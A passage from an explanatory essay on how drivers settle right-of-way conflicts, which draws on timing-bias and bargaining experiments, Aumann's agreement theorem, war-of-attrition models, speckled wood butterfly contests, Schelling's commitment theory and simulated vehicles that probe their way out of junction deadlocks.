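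Rivalry with the other student can't explain this, because the figure at a tie was 75% when a mechanical tapper took the partner's place and 67% with an audible click. Tang and McBeath (2020), in *Egocentric Temporal Order Bias Robust Across Manipulations of Cue Predictability*, found the bias again when a countdown let the students anticipate the moment to touch (64%) and when a click replaced the starting light (66%). Their earlier paper suggests that people experience their own planned actions almost as they happen and outside events slightly later.

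If two such people meet at random and judge independently, both will think they were first in about 45% of exact ties, and each will think the other was first in about 11%. In the arrival model, a 67% chance of claiming a tie corresponds to a bias of 0.44σ, less than half the bias that produced mutual claims in 71% of ties. Reaching a stop line also takes longer than a touch, and a driver mostly sees it rather than feels it. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 70 centimetres in 51 milliseconds, so a bias of that size would matter only when the cars were almost level.

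Judgments about what one deserves can be much more biased. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 49 pairs of business students play the two sides of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff was asking for $100,000. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and were rewarded for accurately predicting what a judge had awarded. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. Their results counted towards their course grades.

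In the 26 pairs that only read the case and negotiated, plaintiffs predicted awards about $22,000 higher than defendants did, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their predictions differed by less than $5,000, and only one pair failed to settle. The researchers assigned pairs at random, so the difference is good evidence that one-sided reading of the case caused many of the failures.

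Telling people about the bias helped much less. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, disputants who learned about it expected to find it in the other side and seemed to think they were immune themselves. Their predictions remained just as biased, and they settled no more often.

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) traced self-serving bias to selective evaluation of information, and reported signs of it among Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards as well as students. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated an earlier experiment from this series, in which knowing one's role made it harder to settle. Their results largely matched the original.

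A glance at a stop line gives drivers less material to be selective about than a lawsuit gives each side. A priority rule with several parts is more like the lawsuit. If one driver reached the line first and the other came to a full stop first, each can honestly give more weight to the part of the rule that favours them.

### Whether rational drivers can go on disagreeing

When two cars have braked nose to nose, each driver has learned that the other also thought they had priority. A reasonable driver should take that as evidence that their own claim may be wrong.

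Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have quite different information. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

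The proof averages each person's probability for the event over P, the set of possibilities consistent with their common knowledge. The first person's information divides P into separate cases. Since it is common knowledge that the first person's probability is q₁, it must be q₁ in every case, so the average over P is also q₁. The second person's information divides P differently, but by the same reasoning the average is q₂. Both averages equal the probability of the event given P, so q₁ = q₂.

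Two rational drivers with a common prior can each believe they were probably first, but the same averaging shows that they can't keep believing it once both beliefs are common knowledge. Suppose it were common knowledge that A thinks A was probably first and that B thinks B was probably first. Averaging over A's cases would put the probability that A was first above one half, and averaging over B's cases would put that same probability below one half, which is a contradiction.

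Two people can disagree even when each knows what the other thinks. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, which can be numbered 1 to 4, and an event that happens in states 1 and 4. One person can tell only whether the state is in the first pair or the second, and the other can tell only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, the first person gives the event a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/3. Each knows the other's number, but they can still disagree because the second person can't rule out state 3, in which the first wouldn't know whether the second's number was 1/3 or 1.

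Aumann also describes two people who start with the view that every degree of bias in a coin is equally likely, and then each toss it once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Two drivers at a crossing learn less from each other than this. A claim shows that the other driver saw themselves ahead, but not by how much. To work out what the claim is worth, take the arrival model with every lead equally likely beforehand, and suppose that A has seen a lead of x in A's own favour. After learning that B claims priority too, A's best estimate of the true lead is

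x − (σ/√2) × φ(a)/Φ(−a), where a = x/(σ√2).

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ(−a) is the area under the curve to the left of −a, which is the probability that B would claim priority given what A saw. If A saw a lead of 0.5σ, then a is 0.354, φ(a) is 0.375 and Φ(−a) is 0.362. The correction is 0.707 × 0.375/0.362, or 0.73σ, so A should now estimate that it was 0.23σ behind.

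The correction is larger than the lead because B's claim could have come from either a small or a large lead for B. B, who also saw a lead of 0.5σ, reasons the same way and concludes that B was behind. If both act on their new estimates, each defers to the other. Only a driver who saw a lead of more than about 0.87σ should still claim priority after learning that the other driver also claims it.

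Rethinking helps when the drivers' evidence differs in strength. When both drivers claim priority at a true tie, each has a 39% chance of having seen evidence stronger than 0.87σ. After one round of rethinking, exactly one driver still claims priority in 47% of these cases, both yield in 38%, and both still claim it in 15%.

If both saw a lead of exactly 0.5σ, more rounds won't separate them. When each sees the other back off, each learns that the lead the other saw was smaller than 0.87σ. That is weaker evidence than the original claim seemed to be, and each now estimates being 0.05σ ahead, so both claim priority again. They keep making the same choice as each other in every round while their estimates shrink towards zero. Eventually they agree, as Aumann's theorem requires, that they arrived together. The rule "first come, first go" then gives neither driver priority, and they are back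 in the symmetric game.

Aumann considered several reasons why people keep disagreeing outside the model. One is that they may not share a prior. He cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann remarks that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. He didn't think the evidence was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic bias.

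That suspicion is enough to keep both agents claiming priority. Suppose A saw a lead of 0.5σ but believes that B sees every encounter shifted by σ in B's favour. A then learns much less from B's claim and lowers its estimate only to 0.08σ ahead. If B thinks the same of A, neither gives up its claim. The students who heard about self-serving bias and looked for it only in their opponents similarly found a reason to discount the other side's view while keeping their own.

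A driver may also not know how good the other's view was. Aumann extends his coin example to two people who each toss several times without knowing how often the other has tossed. Neither knows how much evidence the other's estimate is based on, so they may not agree after one exchange and may have to revise and report their estimates several times. People can do this in a conversation, but two drivers approaching the same patch of road have only a second or two, and may be able to show each other little more than whether they are slowing down.

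### A junction where the rules run in a circle

Sometimes the rules give no driver priority, even when every driver sees the situation correctly. This can happen at an unsigned T-junction in Germany, Austria or the Netherlands when three cars arrive together. Suppose the stem of the T is at the bottom, the car from the left is going straight on, and the other two are turning left. Drivers must give way to traffic from their right, so the car from the left has to wait for the one from the bottom, and the car from the bottom has to wait for the one from the right. The car from the right is turning across oncoming traffic, so it has to wait for the one from the left. All three must yield, so the drivers have to decide among themselves who goes first. In five hours of observation at one T-junction, about 9% of the interactions between vehicles were of this kind.

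Strelau and Deml (2026), in *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations*, tested whether drivers notice when the rules don't determine who goes first. They showed 140 people online videos of a 50-metre approach to such a junction, filmed from the driver's seat in a driving simulator. All three cars approached at 30 kilometres an hour and braked in the same way, and the video ended a second before they stopped. Each person saw the junction from all three directions, along with other junctions where the rules did determine who went first. Everyone estimated how likely they were to go first, and 33 of them also said who had priority.

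That group misjudged priority in 94% of cases. Almost all of them named one of the cars, and their choice depended on where they were sitting.

| Who has priority? | Seen from the left | Seen from the right | Seen from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car from the left | 6% (self) | 49% | 13% |
| The car from the right | 44% | 32% (self) | 81% |
| The car from the bottom | 39% | 12% | 2% (self) |
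| Nobody (correct) | 7% | 6% | 4% |

Suppose three such drivers met and judged independently. None would claim priority in about 63% of cases, exactly one would in about 35%, and two or more would in about 3%, so mutual deferral would be about twenty times as common as conflicting claims. All three would name the same car in only about 12% of cases. These figures are rough, and real drivers' judgments are unlikely to be fully independent because they watch the same scene.

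A self-serving bias would produce the opposite result. The same people said the car from the right had priority in 81% of cases when they watched it from the bottom approach, but in only 32% when it was their own car. They were also less likely to give their own car priority on the other two approaches. The lawsuit may differ because the students there could gain from a generous reading of their case. The people watching the videos gained nothing by going first, and they viewed the crossing from a car that was already braking.

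Drivers mostly favoured the car from the right, and many of their errors seem to come from applying the familiar rule about giving way to the right while forgetting the rule about turning across oncoming traffic. Some had also missed where the other cars were heading. When Strelau and Deml asked a separate group about this, people got at least one car's direction wrong in 23% of cases. Misread directions can't be the main cause, because when all 140 participants later saw a diagram of the junction, with arrows for each car and no time limit, only 16% recognised that nobody had priority.

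People who thought they had priority gave themselves a high chance of going first. Those who correctly saw that nobody had priority were about as reluctant to go as those who thought another car had it. The estimates averaged 21% across all 140 people, whereas accurate estimates would average 33%, because one of the three cars has to go first. *Drive first or yield?* (Strelau and Deml, 2025) reports averages of 19%, 24% and 24% from three similar online studies with a total of 98 people. Objects on the pavement, varied house fronts and crowds of pedestrians made no detectable difference to these estimates, but the direction of approach did. People arriving from the bottom put their chances at only 10% to 12%.

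None of these people risked a collision or lost time, and the videos ended before the cars stopped, so the studies can't show what three drivers would do while waiting. The number of cars may also matter. Earlier German research cited by Strelau and Deml found that drivers at T-junctions felt more comfortable when somebody else went first. At narrow passages with only two cars, they preferred to go first, so conflicting claims may be more common there than at the T-junction.

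## What happens when neither gives way

On a narrow bridge, a mutual claim is more like the start of a second game than the single loss of 30 seconds per driver in the payoff table. The two drivers have braked nose to nose. Either can end the standoff by giving way, but each would rather the other did. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Both sides lose time while they wait, and the first to give way crosses second. Maynard Smith analysed it in 1974 as a model of animal displays, by which he meant contests without physical contact that are won by whichever animal carries on longer.

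### How long two equal drivers wait

Let c be what each driver loses by waiting one second, and v what a driver gains by going first instead of second. As in the crossing game, there are two lopsided equilibria. In each, one driver holds out and the other concedes at once, and identical drivers have no way to choose between the two equilibria.

A fixed waiting time doesn't work either. If every driver conceded after exactly five seconds, a driver who held out a fraction longer would win every time. In a symmetric equilibrium the waiting times therefore have to vary. Suppose B concedes at a rate of r per second, so that in any very short time dt the chance that B concedes is r × dt. By waiting that long, A pays c × dt and gains v with probability r × dt. If rv is greater than c, A should keep waiting, and if it is smaller, A should concede now. A is willing to do either only if rv = c, which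 gives

r = c/v.

B is in the same position, so A also concedes at the rate c/v. The rate stays constant because the drivers can't recover the time they have already lost, so they face the same choice after a minute as after a second. The chance that a driver is prepared to wait longer than t seconds is therefore e^(−ct/v), which is the negative exponential distribution that Maynard Smith found for displays.

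An onlooker sees only the shorter of the two planned waits, because the standoff ends as soon as one side gives way. Parker and Thompson, in *Dung Fly Struggles*, had to allow for this when they tested the model on fighting flies. Each driver concedes at the rate c/v, so the standoff ends at the rate 2c/v and lasts v/(2c) seconds on average. The table uses c = 1, so each second of waiting counts as one second lost.

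| | v = 3: the loser lets one car pass | v = 30: the loser reverses down a lane |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait a driver is prepared for | 3 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Average length of the standoff | 1.5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Chance that it lasts more than 10 seconds | 0.1% | 51% |
| Chance that it lasts more than a minute | practically none | 2% |
| Average total loss per driver | 3 seconds | 30 seconds |

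The last row equals what a driver would lose by conceding at once. Each driver wins half the time, which is worth v/2 on average, and loses v/2 by waiting. Together, the two drivers use up the whole value of going first in settling who gets it. More comfortable cars wouldn't reduce this loss, because if c fell to a half, the standoff would last twice as long.

Oddly, in equilibrium the driver with more to lose by reversing is more likely to reverse. Suppose A would need 30 seconds to reverse and B only 20. Each driver has to concede at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and reversing, so A concedes at a rate of 1/20 per second and B at 1/30. A therefore reverses in 60% of standoffs.

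### Drivers who never concede

In the cases so far, both drivers have been willing to give way eventually. A driver who is certain of having priority and thinks the other driver is mistaken may never give way. When two drivers who won't give way meet, the deadlock lasts until someone else intervenes, even though waiting is as bad for them as for anyone else.

Obstinate people affect how others behave, even when they are rare. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, the economists Abreu and Gul (2000) studied two people dividing a sum of money, either of whom may be obstinate, demanding a fixed share and rejecting anything less. A flexible player can pretend to be obstinate. When players can make offers frequently, a flexible player who drops the pretence accepts the other's demand almost immediately, so the bargaining becomes a war of attrition. If neither player ever concedes, both get nothing.

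The same reasoning works on the bridge. Take v = 30 and c = 1, and suppose that each driver has a 1% chance of being stubborn. Drivers as a whole must still concede at the rate c/v, because that is what keeps a flexible opponent indifferent. But only flexible drivers concede, so a driver who is still there looks more and more likely to be stubborn. The probability is 7% after one minute and 55% after two. It reaches 100% at

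T = (v/c) × ln(1/z),

where z is the initial probability of being stubborn. Here T is 138 seconds. Every flexible driver has conceded by then, and two drivers who are still facing each other will stay there for good. That happens in one encounter in 10,000.

Flexible drivers also become slightly less patient: they are willing to wait 28.6 seconds on average instead of 30, and none waits more than 138 seconds. If one driver in ten were stubborn, the average would fall to about 22 seconds and the limit to 69.

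The effect is much larger when one driver is more likely to be stubborn than the other. Suppose the probability is 2% for A and 1% for B. Flexible drivers on both sides must all have conceded by the same moment. If every flexible A had conceded earlier, a flexible B would have no reason to keep waiting and would concede at once. A flexible A would then spend the last few seconds holding out for B's concession instead of conceding at the equilibrium rate. For both sides to finish together, B has to concede at the very start with probability 1/2, so that a B who is still waiting has a 2% chance of being stubborn, the same as A.

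A flexible A gains 15 seconds on average from this, and a flexible B gains nothing. Only the ratio of their probabilities of being stubborn matters, so two in a million against one in a million would have the same effect. If A might be stubborn and B certainly isn't, B always concedes at once. A driver therefore benefits from being known as stubborn before reaching the bridge.

Stubborn drivers also remove the odd result about unequal stakes, so the driver with less to lose now usually gives way. Suppose A, who needs 30 seconds to reverse, and B, who needs 20, each have a 1% chance of being stubborn. All flexible drivers in A's position would have given way by 92 seconds, and all those in B's by 138. This makes B the weaker side, and B concedes at the start with probability 78%. If the chance of stubbornness is one in a million, that probability rises to 99%, which fits Abreu and Gul's finding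 that delay disappears as obstinate types become rare. Identical drivers are an exception because neither is weaker, and their average standoff goes back to 15 seconds.

People seem to copy stubborn opponents when it pays. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran Abreu and Gul's game in a laboratory with obstinate types built in, and their subjects imitated those types, broadly in line with the theory.

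### Optimism and delay

A driver can hold out for a long time without being certain of anything. But the economist Muhamet Yildiz found that in bargaining, too much optimism on both sides is not enough to cause a long delay. Making offers gives a player bargaining power, and in one of his models each player overestimates how often they will get to make them. Yildiz proved that if the players will remain optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately. A player who expects the other to be just as demanding for weeks has little to gain by waiting to make an offer later.

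Optimistic players delay agreement when they expect to learn. Each thinks that events will soon show the other to be wrong, and waits for that to happen. Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, showed that such players wait until a date that can be calculated in advance, then agree. If they learn slowly enough, they agree at once. But however fast they learn, the date can be arbitrarily late if they are patient enough.

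A deadline can also make both sides wait, as *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2011) explains. Suppose two people have to divide a dollar, and if they haven't agreed by the deadline, chance decides which of them gets all of it. Each thinks they have a 75% chance of getting it. If waiting until the deadline reduces the dollar's value by less than a third, each expects to get more than 50 cents by waiting. No division today can give both more than 50 cents, so they wait.

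Something similar could happen on the bridge if a traffic warden were 20 seconds away and could rule on who arrived first. With v = 30, a driver who sees a 75% chance of a favourable ruling expects to gain 22.5 seconds for 20 seconds of waiting. If both drivers think this, both wait. If they agreed that A had a 75% chance, B would expect to gain only 7.5 seconds and would reverse straight away. Vasserman and Yildiz (2019), in *Pretrial negotiations under optimism*, analysed the legal version, where each side is optimistic about how the judge will rule. In their analysis, the litigants settle as soon as public information about the case arrives.

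The result about lasting optimism is harder to apply to the bridge. Bargainers can settle early because one can offer the other a larger share. Drivers have no share of the bridge to offer, and a driver will keep waiting as long as they expect the other to give way at any moment.

Suppose a driver has spent 20 seconds in past standoffs like this one, during which the other side conceded twice. The driver expects a concession about every ten seconds, and with v = 30 and c = 1, waiting is worthwhile if concessions come more often than once every 30 seconds. After t seconds without a concession, the estimate falls to 2 concessions in 20 + t seconds. It reaches one in 30 seconds after 40 seconds, and the driver gives up. A driver with ten times the experience, 20 concessions in 200 seconds, starts from the same estimate but takes 400 seconds to give up. A driver who never revises the estimate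 never concedes, and so behaves like a stubborn type without being certain of having the right of way.

### Two butterflies in one patch of sunlight

In the summer of 1976, the biologist Nick Davies got male speckled wood butterflies to claim the same patch of sunlight. He was living in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, where he saw males chasing one another round sunlit patches on the woodland floor. He published the results in 1978 and later described the work in an interview with Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Davies 1978*.

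A male would perch in a sunspot and follow it across the ground as the sun moved, waiting for females. Other males patrolled the canopy above. When one came down, the two flew round each other in a spiral, and the intruder left. These flights lasted less than five seconds, according to *Hawk-Dove and "Rights"*, MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the study.

Davies marked several hundred butterflies with felt-tip pen, through the net, and then ran a series of simple experiments.

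- He caught an owner and kept it in a net. Each time, a newcomer settled in the sunspot and began to defend it.
- He then released the former owner. The newcomer won every time, even after only a minute or two in possession. Davies had expected the opposite.
- As a check on whether time in the net had weakened the owners, he released some of them onto empty sunspots. They quickly took them back.
- He tried to slip a second male into an occupied sunspot without the owner noticing, so that each would behave as the owner. This was very hard to do, and he remembered succeeding only five times.

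When the two males in the last experiment finally noticed each other, they had what Davies called an extraordinarily escalated fight. The economist Herbert Gintis, quoted by Econlib (2013), reports that such fights lasted on average ten times as long as the usual chase. Davies compared these contests to an argument between two people who go for the same parking space at the same moment.

Davies took the results to mean that the butterflies settled disputes by who was there first, as in the bourgeois strategy, and fought when that cue was missing. In terms of the war of attrition, an ordinary intruder concedes at once because the roles are clear, while two owners are closer to the symmetric game and have to wait each other out. The experiment can't support much more than this, because it had only five trials and Davies didn't film them. He was so excited by the fights that he didn't record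 which butterfly came back after they flew out of sight.

The model also predicts that contests should be short when there is little to gain by winning. Davies thought this was true of his wood, where sunspots fell vacant so often that nearly every butterfly got a turn. Contests in Sweden could be much longer. *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (Wickman and Wiklund, 1983) reports filmed encounters that averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days and became shorter after that. Davies's explanation for such differences is that contests escalate when territories are scarcer.

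### What the critics left standing

The main dispute has been over why owners win. Stutt and Willmer proposed in 1998 that a butterfly basking in a sunspot warms up and so gains an advantage in the contest. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell mention this explanation in their review of the evidence in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (2006). It could explain why Davies's former owners lost, since they had been cooling in a net while the newcomers sat in the sun. Davies had not considered this because the males in the canopy were in warm sunshine too.

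Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, tested both explanations on two populations of speckled woods and found that neither temperature nor residency as an arbitrary cue settled the contests. They suggested instead that more aggressive males tend to become residents, and that winning makes them more likely to win again. Their results also contradicted one of Davies's most striking findings. As Takeuchi (2016) points out in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, both their study and the Swedish study found that an owner who had been away could take the sunspot back from a newcomer.

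Davies has largely accepted the criticism. He told Sridhar that he had been too quick to adopt the idea of an arbitrary rule, and that ownership usually goes with a real difference in fighting ability. He was also troubled that the reverse rule, which is just as stable in theory, would mean nobody kept a territory for long.

Kokko and colleagues thought biologists had given up on arbitrary rules too readily. In their model, a territory's value depends on how often other animals challenge its owner, and an animal without a territory can wait for an owner to die. When every animal in the starting population fought, evolution most often led to full or partial respect for owners, even if all the animals were equally strong. The reverse rule, in which owners give way to intruders, could still be stable once established. They also judged the experimental evidence inconclusive, because most experiments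 record who won and can't separate that from how much each animal wanted to fight.

The finding that two owners fight for a long time has held up better than the explanation for who wins. In *Fighting without weaponry*, Kemp and Wiklund reviewed studies of many butterfly species and mostly favoured the view that residents win because they are better competitors. But they also found that contests consistently lasted longer when the butterflies seemed confused about which was the resident, and they took this as a sign that convention plays some part.

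Birds behave similarly. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed pairs of great tits from their territories and released them after other pairs had moved in. The resulting contests were longer than ordinary disputes with neighbours or intruders, and more often became physical. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win. The fighting also grew fiercer with the length of their stay, up to a point, and then less fierce. This pattern makes more sense if a claim strengthens with time and the worst fights occur when the two claims are about equal. The length of stay shouldn't matter if residents won only because they were naturally better fighters. But a claim that strengthens with time is hardly arbitrary, since a bird that has learned its way round a territory may have more to lose by leaving it.

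Later experiments suggest who wins when both butterflies persist. In *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, male speckled woods that had never held a territory met without clear roles. The more active male was more likely to win, while age and body form had little influence. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, describe an experiment in a large outdoor cage in which males that had recently met females near a territory persisted for longer, and so won more often. This roughly matches the prediction of a war of attrition model in which each contestant has its own estimate of the prize's value.

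Takeuchi doubts that these encounters are contests. Butterflies have no weapons, and nobody has shown how one could harm another by flying round it. It is also unclear whether a male can tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. Takeuchi suggests instead that each male is courting the other by mistake. It keeps up the chase as long as the other might be a receptive female, and leaves when that seems too unlikely to be worth the risk. He suggests that the longer a male has been resident, the less risk it runs by continuing a chase, from predators for example, and so the longer it persists. Two residents could then circle each other for a long time without either having a notion of ownership, much as two drivers can sit nose to nose because each keeps expecting the other to move.

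## Breaking the tie by asserting priority first

A driver who is tired of waiting can start moving. Once one car is rolling into the crossing, the other driver cannot go without risking a crash. An assertion is a movement like this, or a commitment to move, that shows the other driver who is going first.

### Why the first to move wins

Suppose that the drivers in the crossing game no longer choose at the same time. A chooses first, and B sees what A has done. Backward induction solves a game like this by starting with the last choice, which is B's:

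- If A has gone, B loses 30 seconds by going and 3 by yielding, so B yields and A loses nothing.
- If A has yielded, B loses nothing by going and 6 seconds by yielding, so B goes and A loses 3.

A therefore goes. The payoffs are the same as before, but now the first mover gets the better of the two lopsided equilibria.

B might try to prevent this by announcing that B will go whatever A does. But once A is in the crossing, carrying out the threat would delay B 27 seconds more than yielding, so A has no reason to believe it. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling gives the similar example of a threat to bump any car that won't give way. He points out that the person making such a threat has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after.

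At a crossing, B also benefits from A's head start, because B is better off going second than if both chose at random. In chicken, the second player usually fares worse. With the points from Aumann's example, each player averages 4.67 when both choose at random, but a player who has to swerve because the other dared first gets only 2.

Schelling argues that people can gain bargaining power by giving up some of their own freedom. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost $22,000, so the buyer won't do it, and the seller can only accept or reject the offer.

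A driver can also commit to going first by speeding up until stopping is impossible. If the other driver realises this, they have to yield. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that two people heading for an accident may lose the ability to prevent it at different times. A successful commitment leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid the crash.

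### Seeing, believing and stopping

A commitment is dangerous if the other driver doesn't notice it. Suppose B is sure of having priority and will go unless it sees A coming. A loses 3 seconds by yielding, but 30 by committing if B isn't looking. A should commit only if the chance that B will notice is above 90%. If A would lose 3,000 seconds in a crash instead of 30, the chance has to be above 99.9%.

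B needs much less certainty to give way. B should yield if the chance that A will go is higher than the equilibrium figure, which is 18% but falls to about one in 500 if a crash counts as a loss of 3,000 seconds. A driver creeping over the line can therefore persuade B to yield while still able to stop.

B must also still be able to stop. Suppose a driver takes 1 second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 22.5 metres to stop, so its driver must start responding at least 2.25 seconds before reaching the crossing. At 5 metres per second, the car needs about 8.1 metres, and the driver must start responding at least 1.6 seconds before. If the two cars are due to arrive together, the slower driver has about 0.6 seconds to notice that the faster car can no longer stop in time and to start responding.

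*Arusha Perpetual Chicken*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about traffic in the Tanzanian city, describes drivers exploiting this difference. The faster vehicle reaches its point of no return first, which turns a simultaneous game into a sequential one. Drivers therefore try to go fast enough that everyone else can see they won't stop. But if both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, they reach the point of no return at the same moment, and neither driver can yield.

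### When both commit

Schelling saw that two people can each commit before learning whether the other has. He imagines a culture in which everyone treats an offer made with the words "cross my heart" as binding. If the bargainers are in the same room, whoever says it first wins. If they bargain by post, one may sign a binding letter while the other's is still on its way, and then no deal is possible. Given the payoffs at the crossing, A should commit only if the chance that B has already committed is below 10%.

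Being unable to receive messages can help an agent claim priority. A rival's commitment can't deter someone who won't learn of it in time, so a rival who knows this has to hold back. On the road, this would favour a driver who visibly isn't looking, but only before the other driver commits, while they can still stop.

Decision theorists call the more general version of this the commitment races problem, a name Daniel Kokotajlo gave it in 2019. An agent that expects others to yield to a commitment has a reason to commit before they do. The others have the same reason, so each wants to commit earlier still, perhaps before thinking much about whom it will meet. Learning about the other agent can even be a disadvantage, because an agent that discovers its opponent has already committed will sensibly give way. It may therefore prefer to commit without finding out. Two agents that both reason this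 way can end up bound to incompatible plans that they would have avoided by waiting.

A conditional commitment, such as "I will go unless you committed first", breaks the tie if both agents agree on who committed first. If they judge this separately, each can honestly believe it was first, as can happen with arrivals at a stop line. The agents therefore need either a third party to decide the order or a way of committing that makes the order clear to both.

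In Schelling's half-serious solution to the right-of-way problem, insurers act as the referee by letting only one driver commit. The first driver to be fully and visibly insured against every consequence of an accident wins. That driver has no reason left to avoid an accident, so the other must yield. The other driver can't buy the same policy, because no company would sell it once the first driver has one.

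An agent may also be able to break a commitment, but with a penalty. Dutta (2024) builds on Schelling's theory to model bargaining of this kind. The bargainers either agree at once on compatible demands, or make incompatible demands and settle later, after accepting the penalty for backing down. The second outcome resembles two cars nose to nose on a bridge, where one driver eventually has to reverse.

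Drivers have less room than agents in a bargaining model to race to commit ever earlier. A driver who decides before a trip never to yield gains nothing from strangers who don't know about the decision. The driver has to show the commitment through the car's movement. Because a car takes time to build up speed, both drivers can commit partially and then back out.

### A false start that settles the order

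Two cars, A and B, are waiting at a crossing, equally far from the middle. Each can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 4, and each driver takes 1 second to react. A starts 0.4 seconds before B. Both drivers are timid, so each brakes after noticing that the other has moved.

B sets off 0.4 seconds after A, and each starts braking one second after the other sets off. A has then been moving for 1.4 seconds, has covered 1.96 metres and is travelling at 2.8 metres per second. It needs another 0.98 metres to brake, so it stops after 2.94 metres. B has been moving for only 0.6 seconds when it starts braking, has covered 0.36 metres and is travelling at 1.2 metres per second. It needs another 0.18 metres to brake, so it stops after 0.54 metres.

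| A's head start | A stops after | B stops after | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 m | 1.50 m | None |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.82 m | 1.22 m | 0.6 m |
| 0.2 seconds | 2.16 m | 0.96 m | 1.2 m |
| 0.4 seconds | 2.94 m | 0.54 m | 2.4 m |

Both drivers backed down, yet A is 2.4 metres further forward. The earlier start gives A more time to accelerate before seeing B move, and gives B less. For head starts of up to a second, each tenth of a second adds 60 centimetres to the lead. Slower reactions also increase it, so if both drivers took 1.5 seconds to react, A would end up 3.6 metres ahead.

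Drivers can judge a lead of a few metres much more easily than a lead of a fraction of a second. In the model of misjudged arrivals, if each driver's error is typically half a second, both still claim priority in about 17% of encounters when one arrives 0.4 seconds ahead. After the false start, they can compare the positions of two stationary cars. If their errors in judging the gap are typically half a metre, they will almost never disagree about which car is 2.4 metres ahead, so a rule that the car further forward goes first would break the deadlock.

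A could also have kept going when it noticed that B had started later. B would still have stopped after 0.54 metres, and A would have saved time. The timid version shows that an assertion can work even if the driver abandons it.

Pulling forward doesn't break the tie if both drivers start at exactly the same moment. Both stop after 1.5 metres, still level, with less road ahead. If the contested space begins 3 metres past the starting points, a second equal start brings both cars to its edge, and a third puts them nose to nose inside it. A head start of a hundredth of a second gives a lead of only 6 centimetres, which neither driver is likely to notice.

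### Probing a deadlocked junction

Simulated drivers can use small movements like these to escape a deadlock. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats each pair of vehicles as a leader and a follower. Before either has entered the junction, the closer vehicle leads. If they are about equally close, the vehicle on the right leads. If that rule doesn't decide it, a vehicle going straight leads one that is turning.

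Because of its reaction time, a follower can't respond to the leader's action the instant it happens, so it assumes the worst about what the leader may do and picks the action that turns out least badly in that case. The leader knows the follower will be cautious, so it can be bolder. In effect, this rule gives the leader a first-mover advantage even when both act at the same moment.

The arrangement fails when no vehicle leads, either because the rules are circular or because two vehicles are so evenly placed that each treats itself as the follower. When every vehicle in the conflict has stopped and none plans to move, Li and colleagues give each a fixed chance of making a "probing acceleration", the gentlest forward acceleration available to it. They based this on human drivers, who often break a deadlock by edging forward.

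In one simulation, eight vehicles reached a symmetrical junction at the same moment and stopped. One then made a random probing movement that put it closer to the middle than the others, so under the ordinary rule it had priority over each of them. It crossed first, and the rest followed in clockwise order under the same rule, with no further random movement needed.

Li and colleagues then ran 100 random scenarios for each combination of three, four or five roads and two to ten vehicles. No collisions or deadlocks occurred with two or four vehicles at three-way or four-way junctions. In the hardest case, ten vehicles at a five-way junction, 84% of runs succeeded. With six vehicles at a four-way junction, about 3% of runs failed, compared with almost half under an earlier scheme in which vehicles chose only between stopping and going.

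Most of the collisions happened because two or more vehicles probed at once. The program blocks any probe that would hit a stationary vehicle, but two probes that are each safe alone can still cause a collision when made together. This is the same problem of simultaneous commitment, but at walking speed. Human drivers can also look at each other and gesture, which the simulated drivers couldn't.

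### What people do when they merge

Olger Siebinga and colleagues studied pairs of people in linked driving simulators, each controlling one of two cars that had to merge into a single lane. The cars' starting positions and speeds explained much of who merged first and how long the conflict lasted. The drivers mostly held a steady acceleration and changed it at a few distinct moments. That may make an assertion of priority easier to read, since the other driver sees a definite change followed by consistent movement. It also means two drivers can hold incompatible decisions for a while before either reconsiders.

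A computer model that Markkula and colleagues published in 2023 helps explain why people assert themselves through movement. Its simulated drivers and pedestrians see imperfectly, form beliefs about each other's intentions, and act once they have enough evidence. The model reproduced several behaviours seen on real roads, including drivers using their speed to assert priority over a pedestrian. Simpler versions couldn't account for all of them. If the model is right, drivers can have a reason to speed up besides arriving sooner, because the change in speed also affects what the pedestrian expects.

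### Sequential chicken

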